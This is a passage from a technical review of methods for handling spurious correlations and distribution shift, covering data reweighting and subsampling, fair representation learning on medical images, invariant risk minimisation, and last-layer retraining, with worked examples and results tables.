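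*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives a different explanation, based on extreme values. In one dimension, the maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the two classes' closest examples. A larger sample from a bell curve usually extends further from the mean. The largest of 100 draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 10,000 is 3.9 above it. With 10,000 examples of one class and 100 of the other, the boundary therefore moves about 0.7 standard deviations towards the rare class. Cutting the larger class to 100 examples moves the boundary back to midway between the class means, on average.

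If the values are uniformly distributed between fixed limits, even the smaller sample contains values close to the limit, so the boundary hardly moves and discarding data doesn't help. The one-dimensional case shows the direction of the effect better than its size, because the classes must be far apart for a boundary to separate them, which makes both errors tiny.

Chaudhuri and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA by discarding data. They refitted only the last layer of an ERM network on the balanced data, so these results do not show what happens when a whole network trains on less data. They also did not compare discarding with weighting.

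### Changing the loss function

Wang and colleagues argue that weights fail because of the shape of the usual loss. Once an example is on the right side of the boundary by a large margin $z$, its logistic loss is close to $e^{-z}$. Multiplying this by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z - \log w)},$$

so the weight acts like a fixed reduction in the margin. A weight of 16 takes off 2.8, which becomes negligible as training pushes the margins towards infinity. If the loss instead falls like $1/z$, the weighted loss is $w/z = 1/(z/w)$. The weight then divides the margin by 16, and this matters however large the margins get.

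For linear models, training with such a loss provably leads to a classifier that depends on the weights. In one setting with very unequal classes, the test error with this loss goes to zero as the amount of data grows, while the maximum-margin classifier's error stays at 12.5% or more. The best weight for the rare class in this setting is roughly the cube of the usual one, so if the other class is ten times as large, the weight should be about 1,000 instead of 10.

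The researchers then trained neural networks until they fitted every training image, using images of cats and dogs in a 10 to 1 ratio and a small part of CelebA. The new loss beat the weighted logistic loss on both datasets, by up to nine points, but did not clearly beat other methods for unequal classes. On the cats and dogs, one of these other losses scored 58.6% with its published range of settings. A more thorough search raised its score by ten points, to two points above the new loss. Discarding data was also a strong baseline.

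### Models that cannot fit all the data

Reweighting keeps its effect if the model is too small to fit every training example. This is common when researchers refit only the last layer of a network, which has few parameters. It may help explain why balancing only the classifier worked so well in SubpopBench, and why Kim and colleagues found large gains on tabular data from robust training that updated only a tiny part of TabPFN.

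Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out the best weight for this case. They assume two classes with bell-shaped features and a linear classifier trained with squared loss. Let $\pi_+$ be the rare class's share of the data, $\pi_-$ the common class's share, and $\delta$ the number of features divided by the number of examples. The weight on the rare class that makes the two error rates equal is

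$$\tilde\rho = \frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} + \left(\frac{\pi_-}{\pi_+} - 1\right)\frac{\delta}{2\pi_+ - \delta}.$$

The first term is the usual weight, the ratio of the class sizes. The second is a correction that grows with the ratio of features to examples. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per feature, the usual weight is 4, but the weight that makes the errors equal is 7. Once $\delta$ reaches $2\pi_+$, which is 0.4 here, no weight makes them equal.

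Putting these numbers into the paper's formulas, with each class mean two standard deviations from the midpoint between them, gives the following error rates.

| Method | Rare class | Common class |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Discarding data | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Weight of 7 | 5.5% | 5.5% |

Here discarding data makes performance much worse on the common class and barely improves it on the rare one, because too few examples remain to estimate the classifier well. The opposite happened with large networks that fit all their training data, where discarding worked and weighting did not.

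The formula is less exact on real images. Stromberg and colleagues had to replace the number of features with an estimate of how many the network actually used, which was only two or three. On CelebA, the formula correctly predicted that smaller samples need larger weights, but it did not pinpoint the best weight. When only 20 images were used to refit the last layer, the formula's weight gave a much lower worst-class error than the usual ratio did.

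## When can removing group or domain information help?

Removing information about a person's group, or about the domain an example comes from, can help when a model would otherwise rely on a correlation that no longer holds once the model is deployed. If training and test data come from the same distribution, removing this information cannot make an ideal model more accurate.

Even when the link breaks, the available methods often fail. In a large experiment on medical images, removing group information helped against only one of three kinds of bias, and only where the group was easy to identify from the image. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which is designed to ignore whatever changes between domains, has beaten ERM when researchers deliberately reversed a spurious correlation, but its guarantees depend on conditions that image datasets probably don't meet.

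### Three sources of dataset bias

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that train a network to produce features that can't be used to predict a person's group. Most of these methods use adversarial training.

The researchers split an image into two parts. The disease features, $X_Z$, are those that the disease causes, and the group features, $X_A$, are those that group membership causes. In a photograph of a skin lesion, $X_Z$ might be the lesion and $X_A$ the colour of the skin around it. They call a dataset unbiased if the group features add nothing to the prediction of the label $Y$ once the disease features are known:

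$$P(Y \mid X_Z, X_A) = P(Y \mid X_Z).$$

Three kinds of difference between groups can break this condition:

- Presentation: the disease looks different in one group, perhaps because doctors diagnose that group later, when the disease is more severe.
- Prevalence: the disease is more common in one group.
- Annotation: doctors label the same condition differently in different groups.

In all three cases, a model trained with ERM can lower its loss by inferring which group a patient belongs to. Sometimes this is appropriate. Skin cancer is more common in older people, for example, and a dermatologist would take a patient's age into account. Jones and colleagues assume for their analysis that the differences are spurious, but stress that in practice a medical expert has to judge this.

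*No Fair Lunch* (2023), an earlier paper on the same three sources of bias, argues that no method or fairness measure can deal with all of them. It recommends finding out where the bias comes from before choosing a method. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) warns that removing group information can itself do harm. For example, doctors diagnose anaemia at a lower haemoglobin level in women than in men, so a model that used one threshold for everybody would miss anaemic men or wrongly diagnose healthy women.

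### Why removal cannot help when the data stay the same

Jones and colleagues ask whether a method can meet two goals at once. It is effective if it removes group information that ERM would have used. It is harmless if its features still contain everything in the image that helps to predict the label. With $R$ for a network's features, $A$ for the group and $I$ for mutual information, the two goals are

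$$I_{\text{train}}(A; R_{\text{ERM}}) > I_{\text{train}}(A; R_{\text{fair}}) = 0,$$
$$I_{\text{test}}(Y; R_{\text{fair}}) = I_{\text{test}}(Y; X_Z, X_A).$$

Their proof that no method can achieve both on data from a single distribution has three steps:

1. An ideal ERM model uses the group features only if they help to predict the label. A method can therefore be effective only if the training data are biased.
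2. Features that reveal nothing about the group can depend only on $X_Z$. They lose nothing useful only if $X_A$ adds nothing in the test data, so a method can be harmless only if the test data are unbiased.
3. If training and test data have the same distribution, they cannot be biased and unbiased at once.

The second step is not quite right. Suppose a network scores each lesion and then ranks that score among the scores for patients in the same age group. The rank contains no information about age, but computing it requires the patient's age group.

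The conclusion still holds, because a shorter argument reaches it without this step. If a method's features keep everything useful, they are enough to compute the best possible probability of disease for each patient. If they also contain no information about the group, neither does that probability. An ideal ERM model outputs this same probability, so its output had no group information to remove.

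Both arguments assume an ideal ERM with unlimited data and features that contain only what is useful for predicting the label. Real networks also pick up accidental patterns, especially from small datasets, so removing group information might reduce overfitting. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it matters much for large networks trained on large datasets. Many medical datasets are small, so the possibility seems worth testing.

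The theorem fits the results of MEDFAIR, where adversarial methods did not significantly beat ERM, but it does not predict how much accuracy a method will lose. It is also not a reason to avoid these methods when the goal is demographic parity, their original purpose.

### A worked example

Suppose a disease affects 30% of group A and 10% of group B, and the groups are equally large. In both groups, a visible sign appears in 60% of ill people and 20% of healthy people.

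In group A, 18% of people are ill and have the sign, and 14% are healthy and have it, so 56% (18/32) of people in group A with the sign are ill. In group B, only 25% of people with the sign are ill. The most accurate classifier diagnoses the disease only in people from group A who have the sign. It is wrong about 26% of group A: the 14% who are healthy with the sign and the 12% who are ill without it.

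A classifier given the sign but not the group has to use the average probability of illness, 43%. Because this is below one half, it predicts that everybody is healthy and is wrong about all the ill people, who make up 30% of group A.

The table shows what happens when these two classifiers meet new data in which the disease is equally common in both groups.

| Prevalence in A and B | Error in A, group known | Error in A, group removed | Error in B, either classifier |
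|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 10%, as in training | 26% | 30% | 10% |
| 20% and 20% | 24% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% and 30% | 26% | 30% | 30% |

When the prevalence becomes 20% in both groups, removing group membership from the classifier's inputs lowers group A's error from 24% to 20%. A classifier that uses group membership still predicts as if the disease were more common in group A.

But the gain depends on 20% being the average prevalence in the training data. If the disease affects 30% of both groups, the new data are just as unbiased, yet removing the group information raises group A's error by four points. Jones and colleagues define harmlessness in terms of the information in the features, so it doesn't guarantee that a classifier fitted to the old data will use that information well.

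The lower error is also a doubtful benefit here, because the classifier without group information misses every ill person, while the one with group information finds 60% of the ill people in group A.

### The 660 training runs

Jones and colleagues then tested the methods on five medical imaging datasets: two of chest X-rays (CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR), two of skin (HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k) and one of retinas (PAPILA). Grouping the images by age, sex, race or skin type gave 11 combinations of dataset and attribute.

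They treated the original data as unbiased and made three biased versions of each training set, changing only the ill patients in one group, which they call Group 1:

- For presentation bias, they blurred half of these patients' images.
- For prevalence bias, they deleted half of these patients.
- For annotation bias, they relabelled half of these patients as healthy.

They compared ERM, an adversarial method and a class-conditional adversarial method, which removes group information separately among ill and healthy people. They trained each method on four versions of the data for each of 11 combinations, using five random seeds, for a total of 660 runs. They tested every model on unaltered data.

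When the training data were also unaltered, the adversarial method never clearly beat ERM in either group. Its accuracy was close to ERM's at best and more than ten points lower in the worst cases.

With biased training data, the method helped mainly against presentation bias. It raised accuracy for Group 1 by a few points at most, and only where the group was easy to identify from the image. It gave little or no benefit against prevalence and annotation bias, and often caused large losses. The class-conditional method followed the same overall pattern.

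The gain against presentation bias makes sense because only ill patients from Group 1 had blurred images, so blur indicated both the disease and the group. Removing group information from the network therefore also meant removing information about blur, which was useless for predicting the disease in the test images.

The worked example describes an ideal case of prevalence bias, and the experiments did not confirm it. One possible reason is that the method removes too much information. In the example, the sign appears in 32% of group A and 24% of group B, only because more people in group A are ill. The sign therefore carries information about the group, so a method that removes all such information has to discard it. This can't be the whole explanation, because the class-conditional method doesn't have to discard the sign and did no better.

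### Is it about how visible the group is?

In *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) measured how well a network can tell groups apart and found that this affects how much biased training data harm ERM. According to *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), the AUC for recognising the group ranges from 64% to 99% across the 11 combinations of dataset and group attribute. It is lowest for a patient's sex in retinal photographs and highest for sex in one of the X-ray collections.

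In the 2025 experiments, the adversarial method did better relative to ERM where this AUC was higher (rank correlations of 0.60 for one group and 0.56 for the other, both p < 0.02). Jones and colleagues suggest that when the group is hard to recognise, the features that indicate it are entangled with those that indicate the disease, so removing the group features also damages the disease features.

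That explanation is plausible, but the data allow others. The six combinations with the highest AUC all come from the two X-ray collections, and the five with the lowest come from skin and retinal images. The skin and retinal datasets are also much smaller, and adversarial training may work worse on them. The eleven combinations come from only five datasets, so they are not independent observations, and the p-values are smaller than they should be.

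The size of the losses also depends on tuning. The researchers chose one penalty strength for each adversarial method, checked that it was strong enough to hide the group, and used it on every dataset. Tuning the penalty separately for each dataset would probably have avoided the largest losses, though often by removing less group information.

### When base rates differ

*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves a stricter limit on fair features. Many researchers hope to find features that make any model built on them fair. The paper takes this to require that the features have the same distribution in both groups, both overall and separately among the ill and the healthy. If the disease is more common in one group, such features cannot help predict it.

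For a yes-or-no label, the reason is the same as for flagging rates on HAM10000. If a feature value is more common among the ill than among the healthy, it will also be more common in the group with more ill people. The value can be equally common in both groups only if it is equally common among the ill and the healthy, in which case it carries no information about the disease.

Many fair feature learning methods aim at only one of the two conditions, so the paper goes a little too far in concluding that the theorem rules out fair feature learning as researchers usually pose it. The sign in the worked example has the same distribution in both groups among the ill and among the healthy, and it is still useful for diagnosis. A model built on it can have equal error rates but not demographic parity.

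### What IRM tries to do

Fair representation learning removes information about a named attribute. IRM compares domains to find features for which the same classifier is best in every domain.

With $\Phi$ for the features, $w$ for the classifier and $L_e$ for the average loss in domain $e$, IRM solves

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e L_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{w'} L_e(w' \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

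The constraint means that nobody could improve the classifier by refitting it to one domain alone. This problem is very hard to solve for a neural network, so in practice researchers use a penalty instead. For a model $f$ that outputs a single number and a penalty of strength $\lambda$, they minimise

$$\sum_e \left[ L_e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{d}{ds} L_e(s f)\Big|_{s=1} \right)^2 \right].$$

The penalty is zero if making all the model's outputs slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in any domain.

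*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), which introduced IRM, also explains why the method may often be unnecessary. People usually label images by looking at them and use much the same rules in every domain, so the relationship between image and label is stable and ERM has a good chance of learning it. This may partly explain why IRM did not beat ERM in DomainBed, where most datasets contain such images.

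*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) shows theoretically that ERM and IRM approach the same solution and need similar amounts of data if only the mix of inputs changes between domains. If the inputs include effects of the label, or if a hidden factor influences both the inputs and the label, ERM can stay biased however much data it has. A version of IRM finds the right solution in some of these cases.

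### Too few domains

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many training domains IRM needs. They assume that some features relate to the label in the same way in every domain, that $d_e$ others relate to it differently in different domains, and that all of them are normally distributed. If the input is a linear mixture of these features and the model is linear, IRM finds the right solution when there are more than $d_e$ training domains. With $d_e$ or fewer, the solution with the lowest loss also uses the unstable features.

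Suppose there are two training domains and two unstable background features, each varying randomly with a standard deviation of 1. In both domains, each feature's average for landbirds has the opposite sign to its average for waterbirds.

| Domain | First feature, waterbirds | Second feature, waterbirds | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Training 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Test | −1 | −3 | −4 |

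Each feature behaves differently in the two training domains, but their sum behaves the same in both, so it satisfies IRM's constraint. A classifier that uses only the sum is 99.8% accurate in training and 0.2% accurate in the test domain. A third training domain with averages of 3 and 3 would rule out this classifier, because no combination of the two features behaves the same way in all three domains.

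Photographs probably have far more than two unstable features, while DomainBed's datasets have three to six domains, one of which is always the test domain. The linear guarantee is therefore unlikely to apply.

Extra domains help less if the model is non-linear. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a model that ignores the unstable features near the training data but behaves like ERM elsewhere. IRM's penalty for this model is tiny because hardly any training examples fall where it behaves like ERM. In test domains far enough from the training domains, it gives the same predictions as ERM for almost every example.

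They conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in this setting. However, they proved only that the penalty fails to rule out a bad model, so training might still find a better one. In DomainBed's runs on Colored MNIST, some IRM settings did learn to avoid colour.

### Where the penalty differs from true invariance

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) showed in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version of IRM can do worse than ERM even with unlimited data. They reduced Colored MNIST to two yes-or-no features, shape and colour. Shape matches the label 90% of the time in every domain. Colour matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains, and 10% of the time in the test domain. The table gives the loss (half the squared error) for ERM, exact IRM and the practical version with a very strong penalty.

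| Domain | ERM | Exact IRM | Practical IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, colour matches 80% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Training, colour matches 75% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Test, colour matches 10% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

Exact IRM ignores colour, as intended, so its loss is the same in every domain. The practical version relies on colour even more than ERM does. It is overconfident when shape and colour agree and underconfident when they disagree. These errors cancel out in the penalty, which measures only whether scaling all the outputs by the same factor would reduce the loss. Adding training domains does not fix this if colour matches the label more than 72% of the time in each.

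All three models make the same yes-or-no predictions here, so they are equally accurate and differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on the corresponding images, practical IRM and ERM had about the same test loss.

In the original version of the problem, where colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, the penalty in practical IRM leads the model to ignore colour. The model's test loss is 0.375, compared with 0.985 for ERM.

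Small sampling errors can undo even this success. With three training domains, Kamath and colleagues changed the match rates by at most half a percentage point to imitate the effect of a finite sample. No useful model then satisfied the constraint exactly, so a very strong penalty produced a model that gives the same output for every image. A weaker penalty avoids this, but nobody knows a principled way to set its strength without data from the test domain.

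*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) also finds that the practical version does not reliably achieve invariance. It tries to fix this by extending the penalty to artificial domains beyond those in the training data.

### A case where IRM beat ERM

Adragna, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, used IRM to detect toxic comments on news articles. People label comments about some groups as toxic more often than comments about other groups. In their data, 28% of comments about Black people were labelled toxic, compared with 11% of all comments. A classifier may therefore learn to treat any mention of the group as a sign of toxicity.

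The researchers selected comments to exaggerate this link in the training domains and reverse it in the test domain. Half the comments in each domain were toxic, and half mentioned the group. Labelling a comment toxic only if it mentioned the group would be correct for 80% of comments in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain. The researchers trained logistic regression on features from a pretrained language model and repeated each experiment ten times. The table shows the test-domain results in per cent.

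| Comments about | Accuracy, ERM | Accuracy, IRM | Equalised-odds gap, ERM | Equalised-odds gap, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 48.2 | 58.1 | 49.6 | 29.8 |
| Muslims | 48.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| LGBTQ people | 55.7 | 60.5 | 38.2 | 23.6 |
| Neurodivergent people | 63.0 | 62.5 | 26.9 | 25.0 |

IRM was more accurate for three of the four groups. Its gaps were smaller for all four, but clearly smaller only for those three. On data like the training domains, its accuracy was 2.7 to 5.7 points lower. One would expect this trade-off from discarding a correlation that helps in training but is misleading afterwards.

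To check the cause, Adragna and colleagues gave both models direct information about whether each comment mentioned the group. ERM's test accuracy fell by 12 points on average and IRM's by about 3, so IRM relied less on that information.

The gain is modest. Guessing would score 50%, and the researchers estimate that a model unaffected by the false link could reach 80%. They also used the test domain to help choose both models' hyperparameters. In DomainBed, IRM's advantage on Colored MNIST disappeared when hyperparameters were chosen without the test domain. The study also did not include a natural baseline, which would have been to balance the training data so that toxicity was equally common with and without a mention of the group.

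IRM also seems to have found the wrong invariant feature. It scored 62.3% in the test domain when each comment was represented by the sum of its word vectors, which grows with length, but 50.0% when the average was used, which hides length. IRM was apparently using comment length, which happened to be linked with toxicity in the same way in every domain. Length would be much less useful on a website that limits comments to a few lines.

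### When models need domain information

Sometimes a model needs more information about the domain. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) considers hidden confounders, which are unrecorded factors that influence both the inputs and the label. For example, a state's economic policies may affect both household incomes and who receives food stamps.

In a simulation, the outcome rose with the input within every domain, but domains with higher inputs had lower outcomes overall. A regression on the pooled data therefore wrongly found a falling trend, as did IRM and Group DRO. Adding summary statistics of each domain's inputs, such as the mean, to the regression recovered the rising trend. Adding a variable related to a hidden factor in the simulation further improved its predictions in new domains.

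Results on real tabular data give some support for keeping information. XGBoost averaged 77.0% accuracy in new domains with all inputs, but 69.9% when Reddy and colleagues restricted it to inputs that clearly cause the outcome. With all inputs, ERM with a neural network scored 73.3%, Group DRO 72.3% and IRM 64.9%.

These figures are averages over five random hyperparameter settings, which disadvantages methods with a penalty that can easily be too strong. IRM scored only 71.2% even on data like its training data, compared with 83.6% for the ERM-trained neural network, so many IRM runs had probably not learned the task well.

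The measurements behind the theory are also unreliable. On seven of eight datasets, Reddy and colleagues estimate that knowing the domain adds about two units of information about the label beyond what the inputs reveal. These estimates are too high, because the labels are yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether somebody has diabetes, and contain at most one bit. The simulation is better evidence that removing domain information can be a mistake, but it does not show how often hidden confounders cause this problem in practice.

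## Has ERM already learnt the features that are needed?

On the standard tests for spurious correlations, ERM has usually learnt most of the features that a robust classifier needs. On Waterbirds, the network computes features of both the bird and the background, but its last layer gives the background too much weight. Refitting that layer on balanced data brings ERM roughly level with Group DRO, so changing the whole of training brings little further improvement.

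This explanation has two limits. Refitting the last layer requires balanced data or data from the new domain, and plain ERM is trained without either. Some networks also lack the necessary features, especially when those features did not help reduce the loss in training or pretraining.

### Last-layer retraining step by step

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, introduced DFR, which has five steps:

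1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary, unbalanced training data.
2. Discard the last layer and compute the network's features for the validation examples. A ResNet-50 gives 2,048 numbers per image.
3. Keep all the validation examples from the smallest group, and draw the same number at random from every other group.
4. Fit a logistic regression to these features, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero.
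5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different random draws, and average the weights.

The only setting to tune is the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because the refit on Waterbirds uses about 500 images, far fewer than the number of features. Without it, worst-group accuracy falls from 92.9% to 87.7%.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
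|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 |

DFR needs group labels only for the validation data, but it roughly matches Group DRO except on MultiNLI. Like Group DRO, it lowers average accuracy, which falls from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

DFR's gains over ERM look larger than they should because Kirichenko and colleagues did not tune ERM for worst-group accuracy. Against the better-tuned ERM models of Idrissi and colleagues, DFR leads by about 7 points on Waterbirds and 9 on CelebA, instead of 18 and 41.

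### Evidence that the features are there

To find out what ERM had learnt, Kirichenko and colleagues tested their Waterbirds network on the same birds against a plain grey background. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. Even a network trained without any waterbirds on land or landbirds on water scored 94% on the grey images, but only 38.4% on the ordinary ones.

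Many of these features come from pretraining. On Waterbirds, DFR scored 88.7% using ImageNet features that had not been trained on the dataset, but only 53.9% when the network started from random weights. On CelebA, which has far more images, DFR scored 73.1% with ImageNet features alone and 85.0% when the network started from random weights, so there the network learned useful features from the task itself.

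Tests on artificial images show where the explanation fails. Each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder picture, such as a car or a truck, in the bottom half. The label depends on the bottom half, but the digit matches the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. Refitting the last layer worked almost as well as training a network on the bottom half alone when the digit matched in 95% or 99% of images, but it failed on cars and trucks when the digit always matched.

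With coats and dresses in the bottom half, refitting seemed to work even at 100%. This does not show that ERM had learnt anything about clothes, because a network trained only on the digits did about as well after the same refit, at 92%.

The last layer also needs to be refit on data that the network was not trained on. On CelebA, DFR scored 80.7% when it reused images from the network's own training, and 88.3% with validation images. A network can fit its few training images of blond men so closely that their features no longer resemble those of new images of blond men. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed blond men from the first stage and used them only to refit the last layer, the score rose to 89.0%. Learning hair colour still helped the network classify its training images, because the women in them had both blond and non-blond hair.

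### How much of the gain comes from balanced data?

DFR fits its last layer to balanced data, which the ERM baseline never sees, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues also fine-tuned a whole ImageNet network on the balanced validation images alone, which gives a rough idea of how much the data contribute. The network scored 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA.

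By this measure, the small balanced set accounts for 14 of the 18 points by which DFR beats ERM on Waterbirds, and 38 of the 41 points on CelebA. Learning the features from the main training set adds only about four points on each dataset.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Earlier work had found that retraining the last layer helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data. They first suspected that this was because of neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class converge towards one point. The largest group would determine where that point lies, and retraining on held-out examples, whose features have not collapsed, could correct the resulting bias.

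Their experiments did not support this idea. Neural collapse did not seem to occur within the usual length of training. Retraining did not improve on ERM when the held-out set had the same mix of groups as the training set, but it gave large gains when the held-out set was better balanced.

Some versions of last-layer retraining seem to avoid the need for group labels. Hill and colleagues found that they work mainly by balancing the groups indirectly. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), for example, gives a held-out example a weight proportional to

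$$\frac{1}{n_y}\,e^{-\gamma \hat p},$$

where $n_y$ is the number of held-out examples in its class, $\hat p$ is the probability that the ERM model gave to the correct label, and $\gamma$ is a setting. With $\gamma = 4$, an example with $\hat p = 0.1$ counts about 25 times as much as one from the same class with $\hat p = 0.9$. Examples from rare groups tend to have low probabilities, so they gain weight.

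A higher worst-group score also does not prove that a model has stopped using the shortcut. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on medical data and found that it can raise worst-group accuracy while the model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Do robust methods learn better features than ERM?

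Comparing training methods is fairer if each network's last layer is retrained in the same way. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used DFR to do this for ERM, Group DRO, and reweighting by class or by group. If Group DRO learns better features than ERM, it should still perform better after DFR is applied to both networks.

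They used the four datasets above and two others. FMOW contains satellite images of 62 types of land use, grouped by world region. CXR-14 contains chest X-rays, and the task is to detect a collapsed lung. Most positive images show a chest drain, which is a sign of treatment, not of the disease. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with early stopping for Group DRO.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | ERM, then DFR | Group DRO, then DFR |
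|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69 | 91 | 91 | 90 |
| CelebA | 44 | 91 | 89 | 91 |
| FMOW | 31 | 33 | 42 | 43 |
| MultiNLI | 67 | 74 | 73 | 73 |
| CivilComments | 61 | 80 | 79 | 77 |

Group DRO's large leads over ERM almost disappeared after DFR, which retrains the last layer. Across all datasets and methods, no robust method then beat ERM by more than one or two points. Group DRO was tuned for the worst group and ERM was not, so the near-tie did not result from tuning that favoured ERM. DFR also did not improve the best Group DRO runs, which suggests that their last layers were already nearly optimal.

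The results also add to the theory of reweighting, in which example weights lose their effect if training goes on long enough. Without early stopping, Group DRO scored 68% on Waterbirds, but DFR raised this to 88%. Late in training, the last layer relied on the background again, but the network still contained the features of the bird.

FMOW is weaker evidence because DFR's 11-point gain over ERM may come partly from fitting the last layer to newer images. The training images date from before 2016, while the validation and test images are more recent.

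CXR-14 lacks group labels for training, so Group DRO could not be used on it. DFR raised ERM's worst-group AUC on this dataset only from 69% to 72%. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that ERM already weights the features well there.

### Architecture and pretraining

Izmailov and colleagues then kept training with ERM but varied the network and its pretraining. They trained 78 models on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 on each of FMOW and CXR-14.

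The choice of architecture and pretraining data mattered much more than the training method. A ResNet-50 with DFR scored 91% on Waterbirds, 89% on CelebA and 42% on FMOW. The best results with newer ConvNeXt networks and a larger pretraining dataset were 97.2%, 92.2% and 50.6%. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, like ResNet, and the researchers saw no general advantage for transformers.

Pretraining was essential on some datasets. Starting a ResNet-50 from random weights instead of supervised ImageNet weights lowered the score after DFR from 94% to 56% on Waterbirds and from 44% to 28% on FMOW. On CelebA, it fell only from 88% to 86%.

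These results also show that Waterbirds is a poor test of feature learning. A large ConvNeXt with DFR scored 94.0% when its features were not trained on Waterbirds and 94.3% when they were. Its pretraining data already had labelled classes for many of the same kinds of bird.

On Waterbirds and CelebA, a model's average accuracy almost completely predicted its worst-group accuracy after DFR. Each extra point of average accuracy went with about four extra points of worst-group accuracy. The relationship was weaker on FMOW and nearly absent on CXR-14.

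### Accuracy on the line

Similar relationships hold for many distribution shifts. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from nearest neighbours to large neural networks, and tested each one on data like its training data and on shifted data. In plots of one accuracy against the other, the models often fell almost exactly on a line.

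A line fits best after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy with the number of standard deviations from the mean below which that fraction of a normal distribution lies. A line relating accuracy on ImageNet to accuracy on a newly collected version of its test set explained 99.6% of the variation. On FMOW, where the new data were later images and the score was accuracy in the worst region, a line explained 98.4%. Changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of training data usually moved a model along the line rather than off it.

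A simple mathematical model gives one possible reason. Suppose that two classes have normally distributed features around opposite means. The shift multiplies the means by $\alpha$ and the spread by $\gamma$, and also moves the means in a random direction. For a linear classifier and a large number of features,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{original accuracy}),$$

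where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit transformation. No classifier could have prepared for the random direction, so the shift affects them all in much the same way. If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, a classifier with 90% accuracy on the original data gets about 82% on the new data, and one with 95% gets about 88%.

When accuracy on new data rises predictably with accuracy on the original data, the obvious way to do better on new data is to do better on the original data. Tuning and a stronger network can achieve this with plain ERM. A special objective that lowers ordinary accuracy is worthwhile only if its accuracy on new data is higher than this trend predicts. Miller and colleagues left open whether robust training can achieve that.

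Pretraining can move models off the line that relates in-distribution accuracy to out-of-distribution accuracy, because the extra data may contain information about the shift. ImageNet pretraining did this for photographs from wildlife cameras, but on the satellite images in FMOW it only moved models further along the line.

The pattern has clear exceptions. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on the original hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% on a new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can even make the relationship negative.

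### Features and classifiers in new domains

Useful features are not enough for unseen domains, because there is no data from the new domain for refitting the last layer. To measure how much this matters, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on the training domains of DomainBed datasets and froze its features. They then fitted a new last layer to images from all domains, including the test domain, and measured accuracy on other images from the test domain.

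This improved on the best honest methods by 10 to 15 points. Cheating with the whole network rarely did much better, although the gap was about five points on a few domains. The same method did not reliably work with features that had only been pretrained, so ERM on the training domains had helped.

The researchers then looked for a better last layer without using the test domain. Their method, DARE, rescales the features of each training domain $e$ so that they have the same spread in every direction and no correlations. With $x$ for the features, $\mu_e$ and $\Sigma_e$ for their mean and covariance, and $k$ for the number of classes, it solves

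$$\min_\beta \sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\!\left[\ell(\beta^\top \Sigma_e^{-1/2}x,\, y)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{softmax}(\beta^\top \Sigma_e^{-1/2}\mu_e) = \tfrac{1}{k}\mathbf{1} \ \text{ for every } e.$$

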